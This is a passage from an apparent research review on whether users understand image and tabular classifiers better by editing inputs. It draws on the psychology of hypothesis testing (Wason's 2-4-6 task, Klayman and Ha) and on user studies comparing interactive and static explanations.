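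Another weakness is that many programs use the classifier itself to guide the edit, which makes the edits sensitive to that classifier's faults. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) instead compares two sets of medical images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people, and swaps only the factors that distinguish them. The edit therefore doesn't depend on the classifier under test, but it could presumably include irrelevant differences between the two sets, such as the scanner used.

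An automatic editor may also fail to make the requested change. The system in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* tended to leave women's faces unchanged when the researchers asked for a beard, because that combination was rare in its training photographs. A program that recorded only the scores could then report that beards make no difference on women's faces, even though it had never tested a woman's face with a beard.

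### Rejecting a bad edit

A person looking at the picture would notice the missing beard. Kirchler and colleagues' main argument for editing by hand is that the user can check whether only the intended feature has changed in each picture, and discard the edit if something else has changed or the result looks unnatural. They argue that such faults are hard to detect with an automatic method and even harder to correct.

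A user who can reject bad edits can also reject edits whose results she dislikes, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose she believes that make-up raises smile scores and tries 20 edits, of which ten raise the score and ten lower it (invented numbers). She accepts the first ten without checking them. The others puzzle her, so she examines them closely, finds that the eyes or the lighting changed in six of them, and rejects those six. She now has ten results for her belief and four against it. Each rejection was justified, but the count is biased because she checked only the results she disliked.

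Kirchler and colleagues' tool makes this easy. It sorts the pictures by score and prints the score on each one, so the user sees it before deciding whether the edit was fair. The researchers did not study how users make that decision.

A program can apply the same standard to every edit. The object-removal study rejected a picture if more than 20% of its pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area matched the object. These rules did not depend on the models' answers, but they let some faulty edits through. Three people checked 60 of the accepted pairs and judged that the editor had removed the right object in 93.3% of cases, and that the question still made sense in 86.1%.

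Jung and colleagues combined the two approaches by having people judge automatic edits against written guidelines. The guidelines made the standard more consistent but introduced a confound. The automatic editor tended to remove make-up when it changed feminine features, and the guidelines listed make-up among the acceptable changes so that annotators would not reject too many pictures. One of the classifiers they tested detected smiles, and Kirchler and colleagues had found that make-up could shift the score of their own smile classifier. Some of the 26 or so changed predictions may therefore have been responses to the missing make-up.

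## Do people choose tests that could prove them wrong?

A user can edit exactly the right feature and still learn nothing if the score would have been the same whether her belief was right or wrong. Psychologists have long studied how people choose tests, mostly by asking them to discover a hidden rule. The best-known result is that people choose cases that fit what they already believe. Later work showed that this is often sensible, but that it can leave a mistaken belief uncorrected however many tests they run.

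### The 2, 4, 6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident, and let them continue after a wrong answer, for up to 45 minutes. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

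Only six students announced the right rule the first time. One never announced a rule, and 22 announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers increase in steps of two. These 22 had tested fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the successful students. Fifteen of them had tried only sets consistent with every reason they had written down. For 18 of the 22, the reason for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

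One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, and finally 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted the rule, so she announced that each number is two more than the one before. When Wason told her this was wrong, she proposed three more rules, all versions of the idea that the steps must be equal. She then tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer. Wason compares this rewording to magical thinking, in which someone whose spell fails blames the pronunciation and keeps believing in the spell.

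To find her mistake, she needed a set that broke her own rule and still got a "yes", as 1, 4, 9 did. A set that got a "no" would not necessarily have helped her. For example, 6, 4, 2 breaks both the true rule and her rule, "increasing in steps of two", so she would have expected the "no".

Wason's students had an advantage over someone testing a classifier because he told them when their rule was wrong. Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next attempt. Someone testing a classifier sees its scores for individual pictures but isn't told whether her theory about it is right. She decides for herself when to stop, so the students' first announcements are a better guide to what she might conclude than their later ones.

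Wason considered whether the students had assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in the number puzzles on intelligence tests. That may explain some first answers, but it doesn't explain well why nine students announced two or more wrong rules. *When Falsification Fails* (Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt) reports that researchers have replicated Wason's result many times, including with engineers, scientists and statisticians. It also mentions a 1977 comparison of 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 Protestant ministers, which found no difference in reasoning skill.

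### When positive tests can find a mistake

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had drawn the wrong lesson from Wason's task. Most of the students had relied on positive tests, and Wason had designed the task so that these could not reveal the error, because any three numbers that increase in steps of two also fit the hidden rule, "increasing numbers". Positive tests would have revealed the error if the hidden rule had been different. For example, Garavan and colleagues point out that if the rule had been "any three numbers less than 10", the set 8, 10, 12 would have refuted "increasing in steps of two" immediately.

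The important factor is therefore how the guessed rule relates to the true one. The guess may be too narrow, too broad, partly right, entirely wrong or correct. The table gives an invented example of each possibility for a user who believes that a classifier outputs "smile" if and only if the mouth turns up.

| What makes the classifier say "smile" | Can a face with an upturned mouth reveal a mistake? | Can a face with a straight mouth reveal one? |
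|---|---|---|
| An upturned mouth or heavy make-up | No | Yes, if it has heavy make-up |
| An upturned mouth with teeth showing | Yes, if the lips are closed | No |
| Visible teeth | Yes, if the lips are closed | Yes, if the teeth show |
| A straight mouth (someone swapped the labels) | Yes | Yes |
| An upturned mouth | There is no mistake to find | There is no mistake to find |

If the classifier also responds to heavy make-up, the user is in the same position as Wason's students. She turns up the mouth on ten faces, gets "smile" ten times and feels sure she was right. But her hypothesis and the true rule both predict these results, so turning up more mouths would not reveal her mistake.

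She might then straighten the mouth on a smiling face, which many people would call a fair test. If that face has no make-up, the classifier labels it "not smiling", as she predicted. This shows that the mouth matters on that face, but not that only the mouth matters. She discovers her mistake only when she tries a face with a straight mouth and heavy make-up, and she has no particular reason to try one unless she has already thought of make-up.

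Klayman and Ha point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no", such as straight mouths, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. In Wason's task these were the same cases, but often they aren't. If the classifier requires visible teeth as well as an upturned mouth, a user who tests only straight mouths will never find her mistake, while someone who tries various upturned mouths will find it when she tests one with closed lips.

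### Which test is more likely to reveal an error?

A user doesn't know in advance which of these situations she is in. Klayman and Ha show that she can still make a reasonable choice from two rough estimates: how common the result is, and how many cases her hypothesis covers. They define two error rates:

- z⁺ is the probability that a case gets a "no" when the hypothesis predicts a "yes".
- z⁻ is the probability that a case gets a "yes" when the hypothesis predicts a "no".

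A positive test reveals an error with probability z⁺, and a test of a case where she expects a "no" does so with probability z⁻. Now suppose that her hypothesis is about the right size, meaning that it predicts a "yes" for the same share of cases, p, as actually get one. Any case it wrongly includes must then be balanced by a case it wrongly leaves out, so

p · z⁺ = (1 − p) · z⁻

and therefore

z⁺ = z⁻ · (1 − p) / p

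If one case in ten gets a "yes", a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to reveal an error. Positive tests have the advantage whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha think this is usually the case, because people tend to investigate things that are uncommon. Schizophrenia, for example, affects less than 1% of the population. Someone with a theory about its causes will learn more by examining people who are at risk according to the theory than by searching for unexpected cases among everyone else.

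The argument depends on the hypothesis being about the right size. In Wason's task, about one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order. That is well below half, but far fewer sets increase in steps of two. The same problem arises whenever a classifier responds to something the user has not thought of. A user who has identified one of two causes has a hypothesis that is too small, and if it is right about every case it covers, z⁺ is zero. Her results so far would look the same if she had found the whole rule, so she cannot tell from them that her hypothesis is too small.

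#### Starting from the classifier's answers

Klayman and Ha's positive testing also includes a method that needs no edits. The user can choose faces that the classifier has already labelled "smile" and check whether their mouths are upturned, instead of choosing a face with an upturned mouth and checking the prediction.

Suppose she has 1,000 photographs (the numbers are invented). Of these, 300 show an upturned mouth, and 50 of the other 700 show heavy make-up. The classifier labels all 350 "smile". Picking a straight-mouthed face at random gives her a 7% chance of finding an exception to her rule (50 out of 700). Picking a face labelled "smile" gives her a 14% chance (50 out of 350). With ten faces, she would find at least one exception about half the time by the first method and nearly four times out of five by the second.

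A user with an editing tool may overlook this, since the tool makes it natural to start from a feature and see what happens to the score. However, looking through existing predictions works only if the collection contains the revealing faces. If nobody in her photographs has both a straight mouth and heavy make-up, she will have to edit a photograph to create one.

#### Results that are not fully reliable

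In Wason's task, one unexpected answer was enough to refute a rule because Wason's answers were always correct. Edits are less reliable. If adding make-up also turns up the corners of the mouth slightly, a "smile" prediction may not contradict the user's belief.

Klayman and Ha extend their argument to such cases. They write ε⁺ for the rate at which even the best possible hypothesis would wrongly predict a "yes", and P for the probability the user gives to her own hypothesis being the best one. On average, a positive test should then change P by

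2(z⁺ − ε⁺) · P

in one direction or the other. Suppose she gives her hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and expects 30% of her positive tests to fail, when 10% would fail anyway because of faulty edits. The expected change is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.2. If faulty edits alone would account for the whole 30%, the test would tell her nothing. So she should choose the test whose chance of failing is furthest above the rate that bad edits would produce by themselves.

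#### The cost of a test

Outside the laboratory, people often have a practical reason to prefer positive tests. Klayman and Ha describe a university admissions panel that wants to know whether its criteria are right. The panel can easily see how the students it admitted turned out, but to learn whether it was wrong about those it rejected, it would have to admit applicants it expects to fail.

Editing a photograph involves no such sacrifice, since a straight mouth is as easy to test as an upturned one. Klayman and Ha also report that people test more widely when they have plenty of opportunities and no pressure to reach a quick verdict. A fast editing tool provides the opportunities and sometimes removes the pressure too. This is an advantage, although it makes revealing tests easier to run without making users any more likely to think of them.

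### Telling people to prove themselves wrong

Telling people to look for evidence against their own hypotheses has helped less than one might expect. Garavan and colleagues describe a series of experiments that Tweney, Doherty and others published in 1980, using Wason's task. Participants given this instruction tried more sets that could disconfirm their rule, but they were no better at finding the right one. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at once did not help either.

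A change in wording helped much more. The researchers called each set a "DAX" or a "MED" instead of right or wrong. Sets that followed Wason's rule of increasing order were DAXes, and all others were MEDs. With this wording, 60% of participants gave the correct DAX rule on their first announcement. In a later experiment with a harder rule, 88% solved the problem with the DAX/MED wording, compared with 21% with the usual wording.

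These participants made fewer disconfirming tests than people in the earlier experiments. They ran positive tests of two rules, and found where the DAX rule ended while looking for more MEDs. Someone studying the smile classifier could likewise try to describe the faces it calls "not smiling". If she guessed that any straight mouth counts, she would want to try many different straight-mouthed faces, and one of them might have heavy make-up.

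People also do better when the situation makes clear which mistake matters. In a puzzle Klayman and Ha discuss, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Most choose the vowel, often together with the even number, and overlook the odd number, which could have a vowel behind it. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer in a pub must be over 19. They then check the beer drinkers and the people under 19. An auditor checking whether a classifier ever labels a person who isn't smiling as "smile" has a similarly definite error to look for.

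#### Experiments in an artificial universe

Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney wanted a task closer to real research. In their 1977 experiment, telling people to try to disconfirm their hypotheses did not work, although people who did so on their own initiative did better than those who tried to confirm. In 1978 they built a computer world of nine screens containing 27 objects, which differed in shape, size and brightness. Participants had to work out the laws of motion by firing particles from any place in any direction and watching their paths. Invisible boundaries around two thirds of the objects deflected the particles.

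Garavan and colleagues report that participants mostly looked for confirmation, even though half of them had received extensive instruction in the logic of falsification. The few who readily gave up contradicted hypotheses ended further from the correct laws than they had started. Mynatt and his colleagues suggested that people may need to hold on to a theory for a while, even a wrong one, to find any regularities at all.

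Garavan and colleagues then tested 20 undergraduates studying science or mathematics in a larger universe with 55 objects. Half of them learned to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove each one. Everyone worked for two hours and ran an average of 120 experiments each. Before each shot, participants drew the path they expected the particle to take, so they could see immediately whether they were wrong.

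The students with the special instructions understood the universe less well at the end (p = 0.04). One had correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. He tried to disprove this by firing through the rectangle from inside its boundary, where the boundary has no effect, and soon abandoned the idea. Garavan and colleagues suggest that trying to disprove hypotheses was too demanding, narrowed the students' attention and made them give too much weight to contrary results.

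Each group had only ten students, so this evidence is limited, and the explanations come mainly from watching the participants work. The instructions also combined two pieces of advice, so we don't know whether trying to disprove hypotheses or having to think of several was harmful. But the white rectangle is a good warning to anyone who edits pictures that a badly designed test can make them give up a correct belief, and that an uninformative one can leave them with a false one.

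#### What people do with a surprise

Another experiment that Garavan and colleagues describe suggests that the choice of tests is only part of the difficulty. In 1993, Dunbar asked 20 people to discover how certain genes control others in a simulation. Their training had led them to expect genes that switch other genes on, but these genes worked by inhibition. Participants designed tests to confirm their expectation, and the results did not fit it. Some people made it their goal to explain the odd results and found the answer, while others stretched the original idea to cover them. At the end, 13 of the 20 still believed in a gene that switches others on.

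These people had therefore got the evidence they needed from positive tests, but most of them dismissed it. This is especially easy for a user who edits pictures of faces, because she can nearly always find something wrong with the edited picture.

People seem to recognise a useful refutation when they know the answer. In an experiment by Kareev and Halberstadt, also from 1993, participants judged how helpful other people's tests were in Wason's task. Those who did not know the rule rated positive tests highest. Those who knew it preferred tests that refuted the hypothesis, most of all those in which a set of numbers that broke the guessed rule turned out to fit the true one. This suggests that people have more trouble picking out such a test beforehand than understanding why it is valuable.

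### Choosing examples and receiving them

The experiments so far show how people's choices can go wrong, but not whether people would learn more if someone else chose for them. That question matters for the comparison with static explanations, where a researcher or a program decides what the user sees. Markant and Gureckis (2014) directly compared the two ways of learning in *Is it better to select or to receive?*

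MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, describe the task and repeated the experiment online. Participants saw pictures of loop-shaped television antennas that varied in size and angle, and had to learn which of two channels each antenna received. In the easier version, one feature settled the answer; for example, large antennas received one channel and small ones the other. In the harder version, it depended on a combination of size and angle. There were three ways to learn:

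- Active learners designed each antenna themselves and then saw its channel.
- Passive learners saw antennas that the computer had generated at random.
- Yoked learners saw exactly the antennas that one of the active learners had designed.

The yoked group controls for which antennas learners see. Each yoked learner sees the same antennas with the same answers as an active partner, so any consistent difference between the two groups must come from having made the choices. If active learners do better than passive ones, the reason could instead be that they saw more useful antennas.

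In the easier version, Markant and Gureckis found that active learners classified new antennas more accurately than passive learners, by a moderate 0.47 standard deviations. MacDonald and Frank found a larger difference, 0.73 standard deviations, among 52 participants. In a second experiment, with nearly 200 people, the yoked learners did worse than the active learners although they had seen the same antennas.

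Active learners may do better because they choose examples that bear on the hypothesis they are considering at that moment. Markant and Gureckis call this hypothesis-dependent sampling bias, and prefer it to the explanation that making choices merely keeps learners attentive. The chosen examples are particularly useful to the person choosing them and less useful to someone with other ideas. Suppose one person suspects that the smile classifier responds to make-up, but watches another person edit only mouths. She could see ten accurate results and still not know whether make-up matters. Readers of a research paper are in much the same position when they look at its gallery of edited pictures.

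The same bias limits what active learners can discover. In the original experiment, choosing their own tests gave learners no advantage on the harder problem, where the rule combined two features. Markant and Gureckis link the size of the benefit to how well the problem matches learners' expectations, and people tend to start with simple rules. A classifier that outputs "smile" for either an upturned mouth or heavy make-up doesn't follow a one-feature rule, so a user who starts with the mouth may gain little from choosing her own tests.

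This limit is less certain than the advantage. MacDonald and Frank found that active learners did better in the harder version too. Their experiment was online and much shorter than the original, which may explain the difference. They agree with Markant and Gureckis that a learner's expectations probably affect how much she gains.

They also found that people who designed antennas close to the true dividing line between the channels were more accurate. Good choices may lead to good learning, but people who already know roughly where the line is can also choose better examples. In an exploratory analysis of the active learners from both experiments, the relationship did not appear until the second round of training, as one would expect if people first need some understanding of the problem to choose well.

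To see whether such understanding could come from passive learning, MacDonald and Frank had another group learn in both ways. Those who saw random antennas first and then designed their own improved more than those who did the reverse, and they also designed more informative antennas. The second finding is only weak evidence for passive learning, because these learners had already completed a round of training when they began to choose, and any practice might have helped. Still, random examples have the advantage that, unlike a person's own choices, they do not depend on what she already believes. A user who looked at a random selection of the smile classifier's predictions before editing anything might find a heavily made-up face with a straight mouth, labelled "smile".

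Once she had noticed such a face, she would probably know what to test. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer examples that help them decide between two possibilities at a time. The researchers regard this as evidence against the view that confirmation bias severely impairs people's choice of tests. A user deciding whether the network responds to the mouth or the make-up would naturally choose a face for which the two explanations predict different outputs, such as one with a straight mouth and heavy make-up.

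## Do people understand or decide better when they can edit inputs?

People who choose imperfect tests may still learn more than people who cannot run any. Several experiments have compared interactive explanations with static ones, with seemingly conflicting results. Participants who could change the inputs understood one model better, but in other experiments people with similar controls made no better decisions. The results differ partly because someone can predict what a model will do without knowing when it is wrong.

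### Predicting what a model will do

The clearest benefit appeared in an experiment on university admissions. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and analysed the answers of 199 of them. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. They were asked to work out how a model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The model was linear, with one weight for each of an applicant's 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades.

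Each participant used one of five web pages. The control page only listed the attributes. Two static pages let people browse a fixed set of applicants and see the model's decisions, and two interactive pages let them change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision. One static page and one interactive page were "white box" versions, with a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision, and the other two were "black box" versions without the chart.

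Participants then answered 12 questions about the model, such as which of three applicants had the best chance. Three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden so that participants could not rely on prior beliefs, as they could with grades. The table gives the average results, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Page | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
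|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Static, black box | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Static, white box | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Interactive, black box | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Interactive, white box | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes. Both figures are slightly too high for a comparison with static explanations, because the regression seems to have counted the control group as static. Compared directly with the static pages, the interactive pages added 1.8 correct answers without the chart and 1.5 with it, and took just over four minutes longer in both cases. This gain is still substantial, and it did not depend on people's education or technical experience. Trust in the model was about the same in all five groups. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions at all,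 which a better understanding of the model would not change.

People could spend as long as they liked, and those with interactive pages spent over 50% longer than those with static ones. They may have learned more simply because they studied the model for longer. But if being able to change inputs kept them interested, the extra time is part of how interactivity works. It is also unclear from the paper whether the page stayed open during the quiz. If it did, some participants could have entered an applicant's details and read off the answer.

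A linear model is also an unusually good subject for this kind of testing. If w is the weight of attribute j, changing that attribute from xⱼ to xⱼ′ changes the model's total by

f(x′) − f(x) = wⱼ(xⱼ′ − xⱼ)

The formula uses nothing else about the applicant. If a user learns that a higher test score raises one applicant's total, the same is true for every applicant. The flower and smile classifiers whose inputs Kirchler and colleagues edited were less consistent.

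*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a more demanding test of how well people understand a text classifier. Participants practise by editing documents and watching the prediction and its explanation change. They must then edit a document to make the model less confident in its prediction. To do so, they need to know which words affect the prediction and in which direction, not just which answer seems right. Because everyone practises by editing, the design is better suited to comparing explanations than to testing whether editing itself helps.

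### Deciding with a model's help

Most people who use a model want to make a good decision, and only care how the model works if that helps. Liu, Lai and Tan, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether interactivity improves decisions in three tasks, with 1,296 online participants in each:

- In the pretrial task, they predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again.
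- In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years.
- In the biography task, they read a short text and decided whether the person was a physician, surgeon, psychologist, teacher or professor.

A linear model made predictions for each task. Participants studied a few examples and then judged 20 new cases, ten that resembled the model's training data and ten that did not. In the two tasks about defendants, for example, the unfamiliar cases were people younger than anyone in the training data.

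The static explanation coloured the features that counted for or against the prediction. The interactive one also listed the weight of each feature and let people change the defendant's details or delete words from the biography. The researchers varied the help separately for the practice and the test. This made six groups of 216 people for each task, including one with no help in either phase. They chose this size to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect.

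Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than static ones in any of the three tasks, nor did they lead people to accept fewer wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations throughout accepted more wrong predictions than any other group, though not significantly more than those who had static explanations throughout. Participants in the interactive groups typically took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. In the two tasks about defendants, they rated the help during the test as more useful, even though it had not improved their decisions.

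The model's accuracy helps explain why. In the pretrial task, it was right about 68.4% of the familiar cases and 55.0% of the unfamiliar ones, while people without help were right about 60.9% and 55.9%. A participant who always followed the model would be right only as often as the model, even if she understood it perfectly. To do better, she would have to know which predictions to reject. By changing a defendant's age, she can learn how the model responds to age, but not how this defendant will behave. The admissions quiz avoided this problem because every question was about the model.

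In a pilot study with 15 people, Liu, Lai and Tan found that participants either hardly touched the controls or used them a great deal. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another experimented with the first few examples and then stopped, feeling they had learned how the model decided. The researchers added a demonstration video and a reminder of how often people had used the controls before the main experiment, but accuracy still did not improve.

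#### Choosing where a bird classifier looks

Experts with control over part of an image classifier did no better. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues studied 18 people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, who made 1,400 decisions about photographs of birds. The classifier, CHM-Corr, compares a photograph with its training pictures:

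1. It finds the 50 training pictures most similar to the photograph.
2. It divides the photograph into a grid of seven by seven patches and compares them with patches of those pictures.
3. It predicts a species from the similarities.
4. It displays five pictures of that species and marks the patches that match best.

An interactive version, CHM-Corr++, lets users choose which patches the classifier uses, then shows the new prediction and matches. In one example, the classifier labelled a cardinal "summer tanager" when it used only patches of the body, but "cardinal" when the user added the beak. Users can test whether the beak affects the prediction, but they cannot shorten it or change its colour, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about editing pictures.

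Participants had to accept or reject the classifier's first prediction, which was correct for half of the 600 photographs. They were right 72.68% of the time with static explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones. As in HIVE, they struggled mainly with wrong predictions, failing to reject about 40% of them with either kind of explanation.

The difference of 0.89 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Participants worked in 70 batches of 20 decisions, and if we treat these as independent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.6 points. The true margin is probably wider, since some people completed several batches. The experiment rules out a very large benefit but could easily have missed a modest one. The much bigger study by Liu, Lai and Tan was less likely to miss a benefit of that size.

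A breakdown of the interactive decisions suggests why the average hardly changed. The table groups them by what happened to the prediction after the user selected new patches.

| First prediction | After the user's selection | Users who accepted the first prediction | Users who decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stayed the same | 90.80% | 90.80% |
| Correct | Changed to a wrong species | 75.21% | 75.21% |
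| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47.45% | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to other wrong species | 37.89% | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the correct species | 34.57% | 65.43% |

Users were more likely to accept a prediction that stayed the same throughout their test. This helped when the prediction was correct, but when it was wrong, users were right only 52.55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the prediction changed, they became more suspicious, which helped if the first prediction was wrong and hurt if it was right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not assign photographs to these outcomes, and birds whose predictions never change may also be harder for people to identify.

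A stable prediction can be wrong, though it's understandable that users mistake stability for a sign of accuracy. If a classifier predicts "summer tanager" whether it uses the wing, the tail or the beak, its prediction doesn't depend on any one of those patches. But a classifier that has confused two similar species can be just as consistent. Stability helps distinguish right from wrong predictions only if wrong ones change more often, and the user can't tell how often they change.

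Nguyen and colleagues give two other reasons for the lack of benefit. The birds were mostly large and well centred, so the classifier was usually already using sensible parts of the image. The classifier also had weaknesses that better patches could not fix. They expect the controls to be more useful in cluttered scenes.

### Finding a planted bias

Neither of these decision studies asked people to find a fault in the model, which would have required a planted bias. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, present software that makes such biases easy to create, using pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. The researchers plant a bias as follows:

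1. They let the leg positions of the two animals overlap slightly, so that legs alone cannot settle every case.
2. They make another feature more common in one animal, for example by making Peekies blue more often than Stretchies.
3. They train a network on the pictures, and it learns to use the second feature as well as the legs.

Stretchies are imaginary animals, so participants also have no prior knowledge of them to draw on. In an earlier study with photographs of horses, some participants started to reason about riding equipment.

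In a first test, 30 people studied a grid of 150 pictures sorted by the network's score. 83% correctly said that the network used the legs, but only 43% noticed its colour bias and 47% its rotation bias. People could find the biases but often missed them, so a good explanation could help.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used the same animals to compare three explanations. They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192, excluding those who misunderstood the task or copied their answers. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by score. Another saw highlighted regions that the network seemed to treat as the same concept. The third saw rows of counterfactual pictures in which an animal changed gradually, moving its score from one class towards the other.

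The researchers made these rows with an invertible network, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers, z = φ(x), and can turn the list back into the picture exactly. The network calculates its score from the list as wᵀz + b. Adding a multiple of w to the list therefore moves the score in a known direction, and

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

is the picture that goes with the new score. A larger α produces a larger change.

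Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The table compares the counterfactual rows with the plain grid. The network used the first three attributes but relied much more on the legs than on the others.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Correct with counterfactual rows | Correct with plain grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
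| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background colour | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All attributes | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which the grid did not show clearly. But they also made more people think the background mattered, so the overall difference was small and could be due to chance. People who saw the concept highlights got only 32.2% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights often covered the whole animal, and participants could not tell whether its colour, its shape or its legs were responsible.

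The errors about the background arose because the software changed the background slightly whenever it changed the animal. The background shifted by only 0.045, compared with an average shift of 0.662 in leg position on the same scale, but 21 participants mentioned seeing the change and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Others dismissed it as too small. A faint side effect of an edit can therefore mislead people even when they have rows of pictures to compare.

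Some participants expected a relevant feature to fit every example, so when they saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, they decided that colour could not matter. Better pictures would not have prevented this mistake. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while those who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with the exceptions. Anyone testing a classifier by hand could make the same error by dismissing a feature after a single edit that has no effect.

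Sixt and colleagues had used edits to check what the network had learned. Because the software draws each picture from a list of settings, they could change one setting, leave the rest alone and compare the two predictions. Changing the legs reversed the prediction in 41.7% of cases, and changing the animal's colour did so in 7.1%. Changing the background reversed it in 2.6% of cases, not far below the 3.9% for block shape. But changing the block shape tended to push the score in one direction, while the effect of changing the background was essentially random. A user who saw one of the 2.6% of cases where changing only the background reversed the prediction might well conclude that the network had learned to use the background.

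Unlike the researchers, the participants could not edit the inputs. They looked at fixed rows that a program had chosen, so the results apply to counterfactual explanations and not to the testing loop. A study could use the same planted bias and give some participants an editing tool, to test whether people who choose their own changes learn more about the bias than people who look at a grid.

Finding a bias in a model may not change whether people decide to use it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a model to be fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

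### When edits overwhelm and when they clarify

Participants who can edit pictures have mixed feelings about it. Panigrahi and colleagues showed each of their 24 participants 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, gave them about two minutes to explore each one, and asked them to name the most and least important parts of the bird. Half found the image edits overwhelming. An edit could change the picture, the prediction and several parts of the explanation at once, and 11 people had trouble working out what had caused what. On the whole, participants preferred labels that appeared under the cursor, which added information without changing anything else.

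The edits did help some people understand the explanations. One explanation listed parts of the bird in a bar chart and crossed out those that did not appear in the picture. Sixteen people found the static version of such charts confusing. Six of them changed the bird, saw how the chart changed and then read it more accurately. For example, one participant worked out what the crossing-out meant by changing the colour of a part. This is direct evidence that editing can correct a misreading, although here it was a misreading of the chart rather than of the classifier.

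Twenty participants thought the edits helped them understand the classifier's reasoning more generally. But their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the researchers could not check anyone's conclusions against a working model. The short sessions may also have made the edits seem more overwhelming than they would to a regular user.

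Talking to an expert can clear up the same sort of confusion without any edits. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li studied 120 people who had no background in research on explanations. Participants saw heat maps from three image classifiers that gave the same predictions for the same five pictures, and had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. Half then chatted about an explanation with a human expert they believed was a computer program. The other half studied the explanation alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat. The table gives the share of correct choices before and after the chat or solo study.

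| Heat-map method | Chat: before | Chat: after | Reading alone: before | Reading alone: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% | 53% | 37% | 40% |
| GradCAM | 82% | 92% | 81% | 79% |

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one picture. Its maps were much harder to use than GradCAM's, but the chat helped people choose better with either kind. Reading alone made little difference, so more time with a static explanation is not always enough. Extra time alone is therefore somewhat less likely to explain the benefit in the admissions experiment, though the two tasks were very different.

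Many of the questions people asked the expert were basic, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. Editing a photograph won't teach a user basics like what a score is, and Zhang and colleagues argue that tools for changing inputs assume users already know them.

The study's measure of success has a drawback, however. The researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifier also had the more sensible-looking heat map, for example one that covered the cat's head and body and not the background. Participants could therefore succeed by choosing the map that best matched their own idea of a cat. The same habit leads people to trust a reassuring map of a faulty network. Participants' trust in the heat maps rose after the chats, from 4.15 to 4.92 out of 7 for LIME and from 4.40 to 5.19 for GradCAM, but the experiment included no misleading map to test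 whether that trust was too high.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured success. Cheng and colleagues asked participants what the model would do, which they could find out by changing an input and looking at the result. Liu, Lai and Tan asked what a defendant would do, and Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a prediction about a bird was right. To answer those questions well, a person needs to understand the model and also know something about defendants or birds that the model has missed. The results would be consistent if people in all three experiments learned about the models but could use that knowledge only in the first. We can't be sure, because the other two studies did not test how well participants could predict the model.

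The two largest studies both used linear models and let people change individual values, so the type of model does not explain the contrast between them. However, their results may not extend to deep networks. The improvement in the admissions experiment came with a model in which each attribute has the same effect for every applicant, whereas in a deep network the effect can differ from one applicant to another. Editing might be more valuable with a deep network, because static explanations leave out more, or less valuable, because each result applies to fewer cases. None of the experiments described here settles this, because none compared people who could edit the inputs of a working deep network with people who could not.

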